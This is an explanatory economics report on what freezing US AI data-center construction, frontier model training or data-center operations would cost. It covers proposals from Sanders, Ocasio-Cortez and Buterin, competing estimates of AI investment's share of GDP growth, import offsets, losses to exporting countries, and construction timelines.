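# The macroeconomic cost of freezing AI investment and data-center operations

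## What a freeze would stop, and how large it is

An AI data center is a building full of specialized computer chips, with the cooling, networking and power equipment that keeps them running. Companies use the chips for training, which produces a new AI model by passing huge amounts of data through them, often for months. They also use them for inference, which means running a finished model to answer users' requests. The United States is in a building boom to add capacity for both.

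Some people who fear that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe want governments to stop some AI investment or data-center operations for a year or two, so that safety research and law can catch up. Others want to stop data-center construction because of electricity bills, water use or jobs. A government could stop construction, operations or both, and the cost depends on which it chooses. Construction is an investment that may pay off later, while running a data center produces services people use today.

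### Three kinds of freeze

A construction freeze is a ban on building new AI data centers and installing new AI chips, while existing data centers keep running. A training freeze is a ban on training new frontier models, meaning the most capable ones, while existing models stay in use. An operating freeze is an order to switch off most existing AI computing capacity, for example 90 to 99 percent of it.

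| Activity | Construction freeze | Training freeze | Operating freeze |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building data centers | Stops | Stays legal, with less reason to build | Stays legal, with little reason to build |
| Installing new AI chips | Stops | Stays legal | Stays legal, but most chips would sit idle |
| Training frontier models | Continues on existing chips | Stops | Mostly stops |
| Answering users' requests | Continues, but capacity cannot grow | Continues | Mostly stops |

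A freeze could also stop projects that it doesn't forbid. Companies build data centers partly to train models, so a training freeze would probably lead some of them to postpone projects that remained legal. An operating freeze would end most construction even without a ban on building, since few investors would pay for chips that have to stay off.

On March 25, 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, introduced a bill that would impose the construction freeze, and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a New York Democrat, sponsors the House version. Under the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), the construction or upgrading of AI data centers "may not commence or proceed" from the day the law takes effect. "Proceed" means that work on half-built sites would stop too. "Upgrading" extends the ban to data centers that are already open,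 which matters because most of the money goes into chips rather than buildings. The bill does not define upgrading, so it is unclear whether an operator could replace a worn-out server.

The ban covers any site whose owner uses it to develop or run AI models at scale. It also covers any site that can draw more than 20 megawatts and either has liquid cooling or can supply 20 kilowatts to a single rack, the cabinet that holds the servers. This second test separates new sites from old ones fairly well. *Financing the AI Buildout*, a study by Columbia Business School finance professor Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), reports that traditional racks often drew 5 to 10 kilowatts, while current AI racks can draw well over 100.

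The bill sets no end date. The moratorium would last until Congress passed laws that met a list of conditions and expressly ended it. The conditions include federal approval of AI products before release, policies to prevent job losses from AI, and a guarantee that new data centers do not raise consumers' electricity bills. Assuming a freeze of one or two years therefore means guessing how fast Congress would act. The U.S. Senate text would also ban exports of computing hardware for AI data centers to any country without comparable laws. Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez presented that ban as a way to stop a global race (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, 2026).

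The bill has not advanced since its introduction. *US SB4214* (2026), on the bill tracker LegiScan, lists it as pending in the Senate Commerce Committee, and it will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first. Two weeks after Democrats won both chambers in the November 2026 midterm elections, a group of current and incoming House Democrats urged Congress to pass it, according to Times Republican's *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium* (2026). Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, has also called for a moratorium. Newsweek's *Who are Josh Hawley's allies in national data center moratorium?* (2026) names several senators who share some of his complaints, but most of them either want data centers to pay for their own power or support only state and local pauses. New York has passed a state moratorium, and by August fourteen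 other states had considered restrictions, according to The New Yorker Radio Hour's *Bernie Sanders Takes on Data Centers*.

Calls for a training freeze are older. In March 2023 more than 1,000 researchers and business leaders signed an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause, for at least six months, the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. The laboratories did not pause. The nearest current proposals also come from Sanders, who in August 2026 called on the heads of AI companies to "stop building machines that humans cannot control". None of the nearly 20 possible Democratic presidential candidates asked about that call endorsed it, though Ocasio-Cortez and Representative Ro Khanna supported a pause on data centers to varying degrees (Otterbein and Thompson, 2026, *2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI development*). Sanders has since told the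 Senate that he wants legislation to pause advanced AI. *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban* (Giella) reported that he also sponsors a Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Superintelligence here means AI with intellectual abilities beyond those of humans. A ban on building it may be narrower than a full training freeze, because it could leave companies free to train many lesser models.

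Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposed the operating freeze in *d/acc* (2025), an essay on developing technology that favors defense. He preferred to regulate AI through legal liability for the harm it causes. If that proved too weak, he wanted the world to be able to cut its available computing power by about 90 to 99 percent for one to two years at a critical moment. He argued that a year of emergency effort could easily achieve as much as a century of complacent work.

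Under Buterin's proposal, manufacturers would fit each industrial AI machine with a secure chip that lets it keep running only if it receives three signatures every week, one from each of three major international bodies. At least one of the three would have no military ties, and any of them could stop the machines by withholding its signature. The same signatures would apply to every device, so nobody could keep one machine running without keeping them all running. Buterin saw this as protection against exemptions for armies and favored companies. It also makes the freeze more expensive, because hospitals and banks that rely on industrial data centers would lose service too. The remaining computing power would be mostly in consumer devices, which the scheme does not affect. A government that ordered a shutdown by law could instead choose which 1 to 10 percent of computing power to keep.

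That range is wide. A cut of 90 percent leaves ten times as much capacity as a cut of 99 percent.

Buterin wanted the switch kept on standby, not used at once. He thought it would do developers little harm until someone used it. He also called it a stopgap, because a task that needs a supercomputer today will probably run on a laptop in about five years. In December 2025, he responded to Sanders's call for a halt to data center construction by saying that an emergency "pause button" would be better than slowing AI down now, according to Basu, in *Vitalik Buterin Pushes Back On Bernie Sanders’ Call*. The two men disagree about both what to stop and when. Sanders's freeze would begin to cost money on the day it became law, while Buterin's would cost little until an emergency, and then far more.

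### The size of the spending

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the market value of the finished goods and services a country produces in a given period, usually a year. US spending on data centers and the computers and communications equipment that fill them is now about 2.5 percent of GDP, or roughly $840 billion a year, according to *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026) by Jason Furman, an economist who chaired the White House Council of Economic Advisers under Barack Obama. His figures imply an economy of about $34 trillion, so one percent of GDP is about $340 billion.

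A construction freeze would stop only part of the $840 billion. American businesses bought computers and network equipment long before the AI boom and would keep buying them for offices, shops and factories. To isolate the boom, Furman projects the 2015–2022 trend in these categories forward and counts only the spending above it. By the third quarter of 2026, that excess had reached 1.3 percent of GDP, about $440 billion a year, and was on course for 1.6 percent by the end of the year.

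Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the growth of AI, measures the boom in a similar way, by adding up above-trend spending on computers, Census Bureau figures for data center construction, and its own estimate for networking equipment. It points out that the method can err in either direction. Some of the extra computers may have nothing to do with data centers, but companies may also have cut their ordinary computer purchases, in which case the AI share is larger than the excess over trend. For a construction freeze, $440 billion is therefore a cautious estimate of the yearly spending at stake, and $840 billion is close to a ceiling at the current pace.

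Company accounts also show the boom. Capital expenditure, or capex, is spending on long-lived assets such as buildings, servers and power equipment. The largest data-center operators are called hyperscalers. Van Nieuwerburgh finds that the combined capex of five of them (Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) rose from about $97 billion in 2020 to more than $400 billion in 2025, an average of about a third a year. For 2026 he cites projections of more than $800 billion, about double the 2025 total. By May, Morgan Stanley's forecast for the top five had reached $805 billion, according to *AI Spending Surge Could Add 3% To US GDP* (Suresh, 2026).

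The hyperscalers' $800 billion is close to Furman's $840 billion, but it includes what they spend abroad and leaves out what other companies spend in the United States. In its estimate for networking equipment, Epoch AI assumes that about 70 percent of the spending happens in the United States, roughly in line with where the hyperscalers invest.

Van Nieuwerburgh works through the cost of a representative training campus that draws 200 megawatts, about as much electricity as 170,000 average American households use. It holds about 1,170 racks of Nvidia chips. A one-gigawatt campus, five times as large, costs about $41 billion, which can be broken down by scaling up the component costs of the smaller campus.

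| Part of the campus | 200 megawatts | Share of cost | Scaled to 1 gigawatt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing equipment | $5.6 billion | 68% | $28 billion |
| Building and cooling | $2.2 billion | 27% | $11 billion |
| Added power infrastructure | $0.4 billion | 5% | $2 billion |
| Total | $8.2 billion | 100% | $41 billion |

More than two-thirds of the spending goes to machines, many of them made abroad. A ban on new buildings alone would leave a large part of that spending untouched, because operators could keep installing new chips in existing buildings.

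Van Nieuwerburgh also expects US developers to complete 183 gigawatts of capacity by 2032 and another 118 gigawatts after that. He projects that investment from 2025 through 2032 will total about $10.3 trillion, an average of 3.63 percent of GDP a year. That is a larger share of the economy than the country spent on its canal, railroad, electrification, highway or telecommunications booms. Furman finds that spending has already passed the level of the telecom and fiber boom of the late 1990s.

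If the projection is right, a freeze in 2027 or 2028 would stop well over $840 billion of spending a year. The projected average over the eight years is about $1.3 trillion a year, and because spending started below that, it would have to rise above it in the later years. The projection is uncertain because it depends on power, chips and investors' willingness to keep lending. If the boom faded by itself, a freeze would stop less spending. Any estimate of the cost therefore needs a counterfactual, an estimate of what the economy would have done without the freeze.

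### Levels, growth rates and percentage points

A figure such as 2.5 percent of GDP describes the level of AI investment relative to the country's total output. Headlines about the economy usually describe growth, the change in GDP from one period to the next. Confusing the two can make the cost of a freeze look far too small or far too large.

An economy that produces $100 in one year and $102 in the next grows by 2 percent. Suppose $2.50 of the first year's output is data center spending. If that spending stays at $2.50 in the second year, it contributes nothing to growth, although it is still part of output. If it rises to $3.50, it accounts for half of the $2 increase.

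Now suppose that a freeze cuts this spending from $2.50 to zero when it would otherwise have stayed the same. The economy produces $99.50 instead of $102, so it shrinks by 0.5 percent instead of growing by 2 percent, a difference of 2.5 percentage points. If the freeze lasts a second year, the spending can't fall any further, so growth returns to about 2 percent. GDP is still about $2.50 lower than it would have been, however, and the lost output adds up for as long as the freeze lasts. When the freeze ends and building resumes, growth is unusually fast for a while. This example assumes that the country makes all of its data center equipment itself and that the freeze has no knock-on effects, neither of which is true for the United States.

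A percentage point is the difference between two percentages. If growth slows from 2 percent to 1 percent, it falls by one percentage point, which is a 50 percent decline. US statisticians report each spending category's contribution to growth in percentage points. They also state quarterly growth at an annual rate, so 2 percent growth in a quarter means GDP rose by about half a percent in those three months.

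A category's share of GDP can differ widely from its contribution to growth. In the first quarter of 2026, consumer spending made up 68.1 percent of US GDP but added only 1.08 percentage points to growth, according to Bove (2026), in *Trump’s former AI czar says the quiet part out loud*. Business investment, a much smaller part of the economy, added 1.48 points.

### The claim that AI is holding up the economy

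David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was President Trump's chief adviser on AI and cryptocurrency until March 2026, wrote on X in early May that "stopping progress in AI would be equivalent to halting the U.S. economy". He added that AI had already accounted for 75 percent of GDP growth in the first quarter. Bove traces a figure of that size to the official accounts, in which investment in information-processing equipment, software, and research and development contributed 1.52 percentage points of the economy's 2 percent growth, or 76 percent.

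The claim was still circulating in December, when an interviewer told Sanders that stopping all AI data centers tomorrow would cause an immediate recession. Sanders did not dispute it and said the companies should perhaps have thought of that before investing so much in a technology their own leaders call dangerous, according to *Bernie Sanders Says He Wants to Stop AI Data Centers* (Tangermann, 2026).

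Neither version specifies what would be frozen. "Stopping progress" sounds most like a ban on training, but the 75 percent figure Sacks cited measures investment, which a construction freeze would cut directly. "Stop all AI data centers" could mean stop building them or switch them off.

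## How much of US growth comes from AI investment

Sacks's 75 percent is one of many estimates of AI's share of US growth, which range from "basically zero" to 92 percent. The economists behind them mostly use the same government data, but they count different kinds of spending over different periods. Only some of them subtract imports, which affects the estimates most.

### Why an imported server adds nothing to GDP

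Statisticians can measure GDP by adding up spending on finished goods and services:

GDP = consumption + investment + government purchases + exports − imports

Consumption is what households spend. Investment is mainly what businesses spend on buildings, equipment, software and research, but it also includes new homes and changes in inventories. Households, businesses and governments buy some things made abroad, so the formula subtracts imports to leave only what the country produced.

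Suppose a data-center company buys a rack of servers from a factory in Mexico for $3 million and pays American electricians $200,000 to install it. Investment rises by $3.2 million and imports rise by $3 million, so US GDP rises by $200,000. If a construction freeze stops the purchase, US GDP loses that $200,000, and the factory's loss shows up in Mexico's GDP.

The GDP calculation subtracts imports only to cancel out spending on foreign-made goods, such as servers, that the investment figure already includes. Economic news often describes imports as a drag on growth, which wrongly makes it sound as if buying servers abroad hurts the economy.

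Economists calculate a category's contribution to growth by multiplying its share of GDP by its growth over the quarter, then multiplying by four to get an annual rate. If computers are 1 percent of GDP and purchases grow by 8 percent in a quarter, they contribute about 0.32 percentage points. If computer imports grow by the same dollar amount, they subtract the same 0.32 points.

### Estimates for 2025

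The best-known figure comes from Furman, who calculated in September 2025 that investment in information-processing equipment and software was 4 percent of GDP in the first half of that year but accounted for 92 percent of GDP growth (Lichtenberg 2025, *Without data centers, GDP growth was 0.1% in the first half*). On the data available then, the economy had grown at an average annual rate of about 1.6 percent over the two quarters, and 92 percent of that growth is about 1.5 percentage points.

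Furman did not subtract imports. He also warned that the figure does not show how much growth the US would have lost without the AI boom. Without it, he reasoned, interest rates and electricity prices would probably have been lower and other industries would have grown faster. He guessed that this faster growth could have replaced about half of the boom's contribution.

Two estimates that account for imports lower AI's share of growth in those six months from 92 percent to a little under a third. PIMCO, an asset manager, put AI's contribution at roughly 0.5 percentage points, and found that it could have been about twice that if the servers and other hardware had been made in the United States. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga, 2026), a paper by three Bank of Italy economists, subtracts technology imports from the two investment categories Furman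 used. It estimates AI's contribution at 0.3 points for the first quarter and 0.6 for the second.

Carpinelli and colleagues find that AI investment added only 0.2 percentage points to US growth in the third quarter of 2025, while consumer spending added 2.4. They estimate that AI investment accounted for an average of around 20 percent of growth over the first nine months of the year, although their rounded quarterly figures work out closer to 15 percent.

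Their second method adds up what technology industries produce instead of what businesses invest. It gives 0.5 and 0.7 percentage points for the first two quarters, or about 40 percent of growth. These estimates are higher partly because they include services sold by data centers that are already running. A construction freeze would leave those services in place, so the investment figures are a better guide to the freeze's direct cost.

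Jan Hatzius, the chief economist of Goldman Sachs, gave the lowest estimate. According to TechRadar's *'Basically zero'*, he said AI investment had "basically zero" effect on US growth in 2025 because most of the equipment is imported, though he allowed that the effect was slightly positive. His estimate is only a few tenths of a percentage point below what Carpinelli and colleagues found. Differences that small can come from how much software an economist attributes to AI, or from whether the imports subtracted include laptops bought by households.

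Some large figures use a base other than GDP growth. S&P Global attributed 80 percent of the growth in private domestic demand in the first half of 2025 to data centers and related technology spending. Private domestic demand measures what American households and businesses buy, without subtracting imports, and excludes exports, government purchases and inventories. Much of the spending behind the 80 percent went to imports.

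### Estimates for 2026

In *How much is AI contributing to US economic growth?*, James Knightley, an economist at the Dutch bank ING, calculates AI's share in several ways. He uses year-on-year growth, which compares a quarter with the same quarter a year earlier and so smooths out some of the jumps. His broadest measure counts all information-processing equipment, software and data center construction, which together accounted for 50.2 percent of growth in the year to the second quarter of 2026. Information-processing equipment also includes photocopiers and medical instruments, so he prefers to count only computers and software, which gives 44 percent.

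Then he subtracts net imports of computers and chips, and the share drops to 36 percent. The US trade deficit in these goods had grown in two years from $20 billion to more than $40 billion a month. Some of the remaining investment is unrelated to AI, so he estimates AI's share at about a third.

Federal Reserve economists Soto, Thieu and Allen reached a similar answer for a single quarter in *The AI Buildout and the Economy* (July 2026). They added up the contributions of software, data centers, power facilities and computers, then subtracted part of net imports of computers and parts. They didn't subtract the full amount because some imported computers go to households, which are not investing in data centers. The fraction they subtracted is the share of capital goods, such as machinery, in trade in capital and consumer goods combined. If that share were 60 percent, they would subtract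 60 percent of those net imports.

Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* gives their results for two quarters, in percentage points of annualized growth:

| | Fourth quarter of 2025 | First quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI-related investment | 0.75 | 1.18 |
| Net imports of computers and parts | −0.61 | −0.45 |
| Net contribution | 0.14 | 0.73 |

In the data used for these estimates, the US economy grew at a 2.1 percent annual rate in the first quarter of 2026. AI-related investment accounted for 56 percent of that growth before subtracting imports and 35 percent after. Sacks's figure for the same quarter was higher than both because it included all research and development and did not subtract imports.

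The Federal Reserve economists caution that there is no settled list of which categories to count as AI investment. Their categories include accounting software and power lines to ordinary factories, which overstates AI's contribution. But they leave out communications equipment, which understates it, because data centers need a lot of networking gear.

AI investment accounts for half of US growth or more in the main estimates that don't subtract imports, and about a third or less in those that do.

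| Estimate | Period | Spending counted | Imports subtracted? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Furman, in Lichtenberg | First half of 2025 | Information-processing equipment, software | No | 92% of growth |
| PIMCO | First half of 2025 | AI-related activity | Yes | 0.5 points |
| Carpinelli and colleagues | First nine months of 2025 | Information-processing equipment, software | Yes | 0.2 to 0.6 points a quarter, about 20% of growth |
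| Hatzius, in TechRadar | 2025 | AI investment | Yes | "Basically zero" |
| Knightley, broad | Year to second quarter of 2026 | Information-processing equipment, software, data centers | No | 50% of growth |
| Knightley, net | Year to second quarter of 2026 | Computers, software | Yes | 36% of growth |
| Soto and colleagues, gross | First quarter of 2026 | Software, data centers, power, computers | No | 56% of growth |
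| Soto and colleagues, net | First quarter of 2026 | Software, data centers, power, computers | Yes | 35% of growth |

### Revisions and the latest quarter

All of these shares depend on growth figures that keep changing. The Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), the agency that compiles US GDP, has published estimates for the first quarter of 2026 that range from 1.6 to 2.5 percent. Econbrowser's *AI Capex and Accounting for US GDP Growth* quotes the Federal Reserve economists' result based on the lowest estimate, 0.63 points out of 1.6, or 39 percent. The highest estimate is also the most recent, published at the end of September in BEA's *GDP (Third Estimate), Industries, Corporate Profits, State GDP, and State Personal Income* (2026). The 0.73 points would be 29 percent of 2.5 percent growth, though the revision may have changed the 0.73 as well.

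The growth figure behind Furman's 92 percent has also changed. *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (Brown, 2026) now puts growth in the first two quarters of 2025 at 0.1 and 4 percent, an average of about 2 percent instead of 1.6. If the investment figures had stayed the same, his 92 percent would now be a little over 70 percent.

In the third quarter of 2026, the latest with data, the economy grew at a 4.3 percent annual rate, revised up from the 3.4 percent BEA had announced a month earlier (*GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026*, BEA 2026). *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* (Rainey 2026), which uses the earlier data, reports that investment grew at a 37.4 percent rate in computers and related equipment and 9.6 percent in software. *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report* (Baker 2026) reports that total US imports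 grew at a 19.7 percent rate after inflation, and attributes most of the wider trade deficit to chips and related products.

The economist Menzie Chinn finds in Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026) that, in the revised data, investment in computers and software added about as much to third-quarter growth as imports of computers and chips subtracted. By that measure, AI investment directly explains almost none of that quarter's growth, which was the fastest in nearly three years.

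Chinn's method probably understates AI's contribution. He subtracts all imports of computers and chips, including those that end up in homes, cars and warehouses. A chip that arrives in September and sits in a warehouse until January counts as an import and as an addition to inventories, but not yet as computer investment. Companies were adding to inventories that quarter. Econbrowser's *U.S. GDP grows more in Q3* (2026) identifies inventories as the main reason growth picked up, and calls AI's net contribution "more modest" than the investment figures suggest.

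### Why a share of growth is not the cost of a freeze

Congress could not calculate the cost of a freeze from AI's share of growth, even if that share were known exactly, because a freeze would remove all AI investment, not just the latest increase.

Suppose AI investment rises from $100 billion to $120 billion this year. The table shows how the increase affects GDP this year and could affect it next year, first if all the equipment is made in the US and then if three-quarters of the money goes abroad.

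| AI investment | Effect on GDP, all made at home | Effect on GDP, 75% imported |
|---|---|---|
| Rises from $100 billion to $120 billion | +$20 billion | +$5 billion |
| Stays at $120 billion | 0 | 0 |
| Stops completely | −$120 billion | −$30 billion |

Suppose companies raise annual AI investment from $100 billion to $120 billion and spend three quarters of each year's total on imports. Estimates of AI's share of growth count only the $20 billion increase, or $5 billion after subtracting imports. A freeze would eliminate the full $120 billion, or $30 billion after subtracting imports, which is six times as much. If companies would otherwise have raised their spending to $140 billion, the shortfall would be larger still.

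AI's share of growth also depends on how the rest of the economy is doing. In the fourth quarter of 2025, AI's net contribution was only 0.14 points, but GDP growth for that quarter now stands at 0.2 percent, so AI would account for 70 percent of it. In a boom quarter, the same 0.14 points would be a tiny share of growth, even though halting construction would cost about as much.

### The direct loss of output

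The direct loss from a construction freeze is the spending it stops minus the part that would have gone abroad. Furman assumes that 75 percent of above-trend data center spending, now 1.3 percent of GDP, is imported, based on about 90 percent for computers, 80 percent for communications equipment and 10 percent for construction. The loss is then:

1.3 percent × 0.25 ≈ 0.3 percent of GDP, or about $110 billion a year

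Furman's simulation of the boom with FRB/US, the Federal Reserve's large model of the economy, also puts its effect on GDP at about 0.3 percent, not counting the stock market. If a freeze stopped the entire 2.5 percent of GDP that goes to these categories, and the import share were the same, the loss would be:

2.5 percent × 0.25 ≈ 0.6 percent of GDP, or about $210 billion a year

The second sum is too high for the current pace of spending, because it includes ordinary office equipment. But spending is still rising, and if it reached 3.63 percent of GDP, Van Nieuwerburgh's projected average for 2025 through 2032, stopping all of it would cost about 0.9 percent of GDP.

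The import share is the least certain number in these calculations. Furman thinks it could be even higher than 75 percent, but other evidence suggests it is lower. Computing equipment makes up 68 percent of the cost of Van Nieuwerburgh's representative campus. If 90 percent of that equipment and 10 percent of everything else came from abroad, imports would be about 65 percent of the total cost. That estimate may be a little low, because some cooling and electrical gear is imported too.

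CCIA, a lobby group for technology companies, cites an estimate that computing equipment made up 78 percent of data center spending in 2024, and a World Trade Organization estimate that 70 to 90 percent of such equipment is imported. Together, these imply that at least 55 to 70 percent of data center spending goes abroad. CCIA was arguing against tariffs on chips, so it had a reason to stress how much the industry depends on imports.

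Federal Reserve staff calculate in *Technology Shocks, the AI Boom, and the U.S. Current Account* (2026) that the import share of high-tech equipment had risen to almost 100 percent by 2025, but only to about 60 percent after subtracting exports. The lower figure matters if some of those exports are parts that return to the US in finished servers, because a freeze would then also reduce sales for the American makers of those parts.

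The direct loss, as a percentage of GDP, is quite sensitive to the import share:

| Import share | Above-trend spending stops (1.3% of GDP) | All spending stops (2.5% of GDP) |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| 75% | 0.3% | 0.6% |
| 90% | 0.1% | 0.3% |

Even a modest loss could look alarming in the first quarterly report after a freeze. If all the above-trend spending stopped within three months, GDP would be about 0.3 percent lower, but annualized growth for that quarter would drop by about 1.3 percentage points. If all AI investment stopped, the drop would be about 2.5 points, enough to turn the 2.2 percent growth of the second quarter of 2026 into a slight contraction. In practice, the fall would probably take several quarters, because deliveries already on their way would still arrive and contractors would still make unfinished sites safe.

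These sums leave out several kinds of domestic spending, the largest of which is software. American businesses spent roughly three times as much on software as on computer hardware in 2025, according to Carpinelli and colleagues, and software is one of the two biggest positive contributors in the Federal Reserve note. Much of this spending is unrelated to AI, and a construction freeze would not forbid any of it. But companies that could not get more computing capacity would probably write and buy less AI software. Most of that loss would fall on American programmers, and lower imports would offset little of it.

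The sums also exclude most power plants and grid connections built for data centers. Furman finds that power construction, which in his figures includes oil and gas, grew by 6 percent over the past year, while other construction outside data centers mostly shrank. He attributes some of that growth to data centers, but nobody knows how many of the projects would go ahead without them, since utilities might still want the capacity for other customers.

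In a training freeze, lost research would matter more than lost server purchases. National accounts count research and development as investment, and Carpinelli and colleagues give the example of OpenAI training a new model on Amazon's cloud. A training freeze would remove that investment from GDP even if nobody canceled a server order. This research is done mostly in the United States, so losing a dollar of it would reduce US GDP by much more than losing a dollar of server purchases.

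The import figures may also include some American income. Nvidia designs its chips in the United States and has them made abroad. Carpinelli and colleagues warn that the national accounts may understate the US value added of such companies if they do not fully record the companies' profits as exports of services. If so, estimates based on the import figures would understate what a freeze would cost the United States.

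Furman's warning about 2025, however, is a reason to expect a smaller loss. If a freeze lowered interest rates and electricity prices, other industries could expand and replace part of the lost output. Furman guessed very roughly that they would replace about half, but he was describing an economy in which the boom had never happened. After a sudden stop, industries would need time to adjust, so the offset would probably be smaller at first.

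A direct loss of a few tenths of a percent of GDP is much too small to support the claim in the title of Noahpinion's *Banning data centers would blow up the U.S. economy*. A construction freeze could do that much damage only if most of the harm came from share prices, credit or other knock-on effects.

### The loss to exporting countries

Assuming 75 percent of the spending goes to imports, stopping the above-trend part would reduce foreign suppliers' sales by about $330 billion a year, three times the direct American loss. Stopping all the spending would reduce their sales by about $630 billion a year.

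Trade data suggest that the first figure is the right order of magnitude. Knightley finds that US imports of technology goods have tripled in two years to $60 billion a month, an annualized increase of about $480 billion. Some of that increase reflects higher prices and purchases by buyers other than data centers. AI-related products made up 23 percent of all US imports in 2025, up from 15 percent in 2023, according to research by Michael Waugh of the Minneapolis Federal Reserve, cited by Axios. About half of these AI-related imports were computer hardware. The rest included electrical equipment, networking gear and cooling systems, so the loss would reach well beyond chipmakers.

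Taiwan and South Korea make most of the expensive components. Taiwan's TSMC and South Korea's Samsung operate most of the factories that turn American chip designs into chips. South Korea is also exposed through memory, because Samsung and SK Hynix, also South Korean, supply roughly 70 percent of the world's DRAM, the main type of memory in computers, as Soto and colleagues note.

US imports of finished servers nearly doubled in the first nine months of 2025 compared with the same months of 2024, and they came largely from Mexico and Vietnam, according to Carpinelli and colleagues. They also find that Mexico's exports of AI-related products now rival its exports of auto parts, long one of its main industries.

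Customs records count the full price of a server as an import from the country that assembled it. A $3 million rack from Mexico may hold chips from Taiwan and memory from South Korea that are worth far more than the assembly. A freeze would therefore reduce Mexico's exports much more than it would reduce Mexico's GDP, and Taiwan and South Korea would bear much of the lost income.

These economies are much smaller than the American one. Taiwan produces roughly $1 trillion a year, and South Korea and Mexico nearly $2 trillion each. If a fifth of the $330 billion were income earned in Taiwan, losing it would reduce Taiwan's GDP by 6 to 7 percent. The same amount would be more than 3 percent of GDP in South Korea or Mexico. The true shares are uncertain, but even half that loss would be severe for Taiwan, and far larger relative to its economy than the direct loss in the United States.

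Suppliers could limit the damage by selling to other countries. Advanced chips and memory are scarce, so data-center companies elsewhere would probably buy some of the hardware from canceled orders, perhaps at lower prices. The export ban in Sanders's bill would cover hardware shipped from the United States, but it would not by itself stop a factory in Taiwan from selling to a data center in Europe or the Gulf. If other governments joined the freeze, as Sanders hopes, suppliers would lose those buyers too. The exporting countries would therefore lose the most from an international agreement, which is meant to make the American freeze effective.

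## Construction work and building jobs

A dollar spent on building a data center adds far more to US GDP than a dollar spent on its computers, because only about a tenth of construction spending goes abroad, compared with nine-tenths of computer spending. Given these import shares, which are Furman's, the building, cooling and power infrastructure of Van Nieuwerburgh's representative campus account for 32 percent of its cost but up to about 80 percent of the spending that stays in the country. Builders and their suppliers would therefore bear most of the direct American loss from a construction freeze.

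Spending on data center construction reached an annual rate of $105.2 billion in October 2026, 93.9 percent more than a year earlier, according to Census Bureau figures in Peck's *Data center boom stays red-hot* (2026). About $95 billion of that is domestic, which is close to the entire $110 billion direct loss estimated above. That estimate counts only above-trend spending in the third quarter, when construction was lower.

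### Data centers and the rest of construction

Data centers still account for only about 5 percent of American construction spending, which ran at $2,186.1 billion a year in September, according to the U.S. Census Bureau. They make up about an eighth of private construction other than housing. Their share of the total has already passed the 4.5 percent that Oxford Economics, a forecasting firm, had expected in 2030.

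Most other kinds of building are shrinking. Leaving out data centers and power, Furman finds that nonresidential construction fell by 13 percent over the past year after adjusting for construction costs, with factories down 22 percent and offices and warehouses down 13 percent each. Wilkins (2026), in *This Graph of Data Center Spending Compared to All Other Construction*, gives a slightly earlier breakdown, also based on Furman's data:

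| Type of construction | Change, year to August 2026 |
|---|---|
| Data centers | +64.5% |
| Power | +4.1% |
| Apartment buildings | −5.6% |
| Healthcare | −10.1% |
| Retail | −10.1% |
| Education | −12.6% |
| Factories | nearly −24% |

The slump looks milder before adjusting for inflation. In October, nonresidential construction spending outside data centers and power was 3.7 percent lower than a year earlier, and factory construction spending was down 16.8 percent, according to CFi.CN's *数据中心建设持续爆发 10月非住宅建筑支出增长* (2026), a report on a Chinese financial news site. Higher building costs probably explain much of the difference, since builders can spend nearly as much as before and still put up fewer buildings.

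### How plans become spending

A freeze on new projects would take time to reduce spending, because large projects take years to plan and build. Federal Reserve economists Brandsaas, Garcia and colleagues (2025) model that delay in *Estimating Aggregate Data Center Investment with Project-level Data*, using records of individual projects from Dodge Construction Network, which tracks building plans. Their measure of investment includes servers as well as buildings.

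The model starts with the projects that developers have announced. On past experience, developers abandon about a third of them before breaking ground. The rest wait an average of 11 months before construction starts, and the model then spreads each project's cost evenly over its construction time. Bigger projects take longer:

months to build ≈ 19.15 + 2.15 × ln(cost in billions of dollars)

A $1 billion data center takes about 19 months to build by this formula, and a $10 billion one about 24. If a company announced a $1 billion project in January 2027 and went ahead with it, construction would typically begin that December. The company would spend about $53 million a month until the middle of 2029.

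The economists forecast total investment by adding up these monthly amounts across all projects. They repeat the calculation 1,000 times, randomly dropping different projects each time, because the total depends heavily on whether a few enormous projects go ahead.

In September 2025, developers had plans worth more than $1 trillion that had not yet broken ground. Those plans largely determined investment for the next year. After that, investment depends increasingly on how many new plans arrive, so Brandsaas and colleagues tried three assumptions:

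| New plans, compared with the 2024–2025 pace | Investment, end of 2026 | Investment, end of 2027 | Contribution to 2027 GDP growth, after imports |
|---|---|---|---|
| One quarter | $413 billion | $357 billion | −0.08 points |
| Same | $464 billion | $612 billion | +0.20 points |
| Double | $526 billion | $921 billion | +0.53 points |

The dollar figures are annual rates. The forecast has held up well so far. Furman's estimate of about $440 billion for the third quarter of 2026 is consistent with it, although his also includes communications equipment.

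The first row, where three-quarters of new plans are gone, is the model's closest equivalent to a freeze on new projects. Investment falls by only 14 percent during 2027, and growth hardly changes. But by the end of that year, investment is about $255 billion a year lower than in the middle scenario, which represents what would otherwise have happened. Brandsaas and colleagues assume that 44 percent of the money stays in the country, which would make the domestic loss about $110 billion a year. With Furman's figure of 25 percent, it would be about $65 billion.

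A real freeze would have a larger effect than the first row shows, because it would stop all new plans and block many projects already planned. Developers might abandon others out of fear that the freeze would last. The economists calculate that if the abandonment rate rose from 33 to 45 percent, average investment would fall by about 18 percent.

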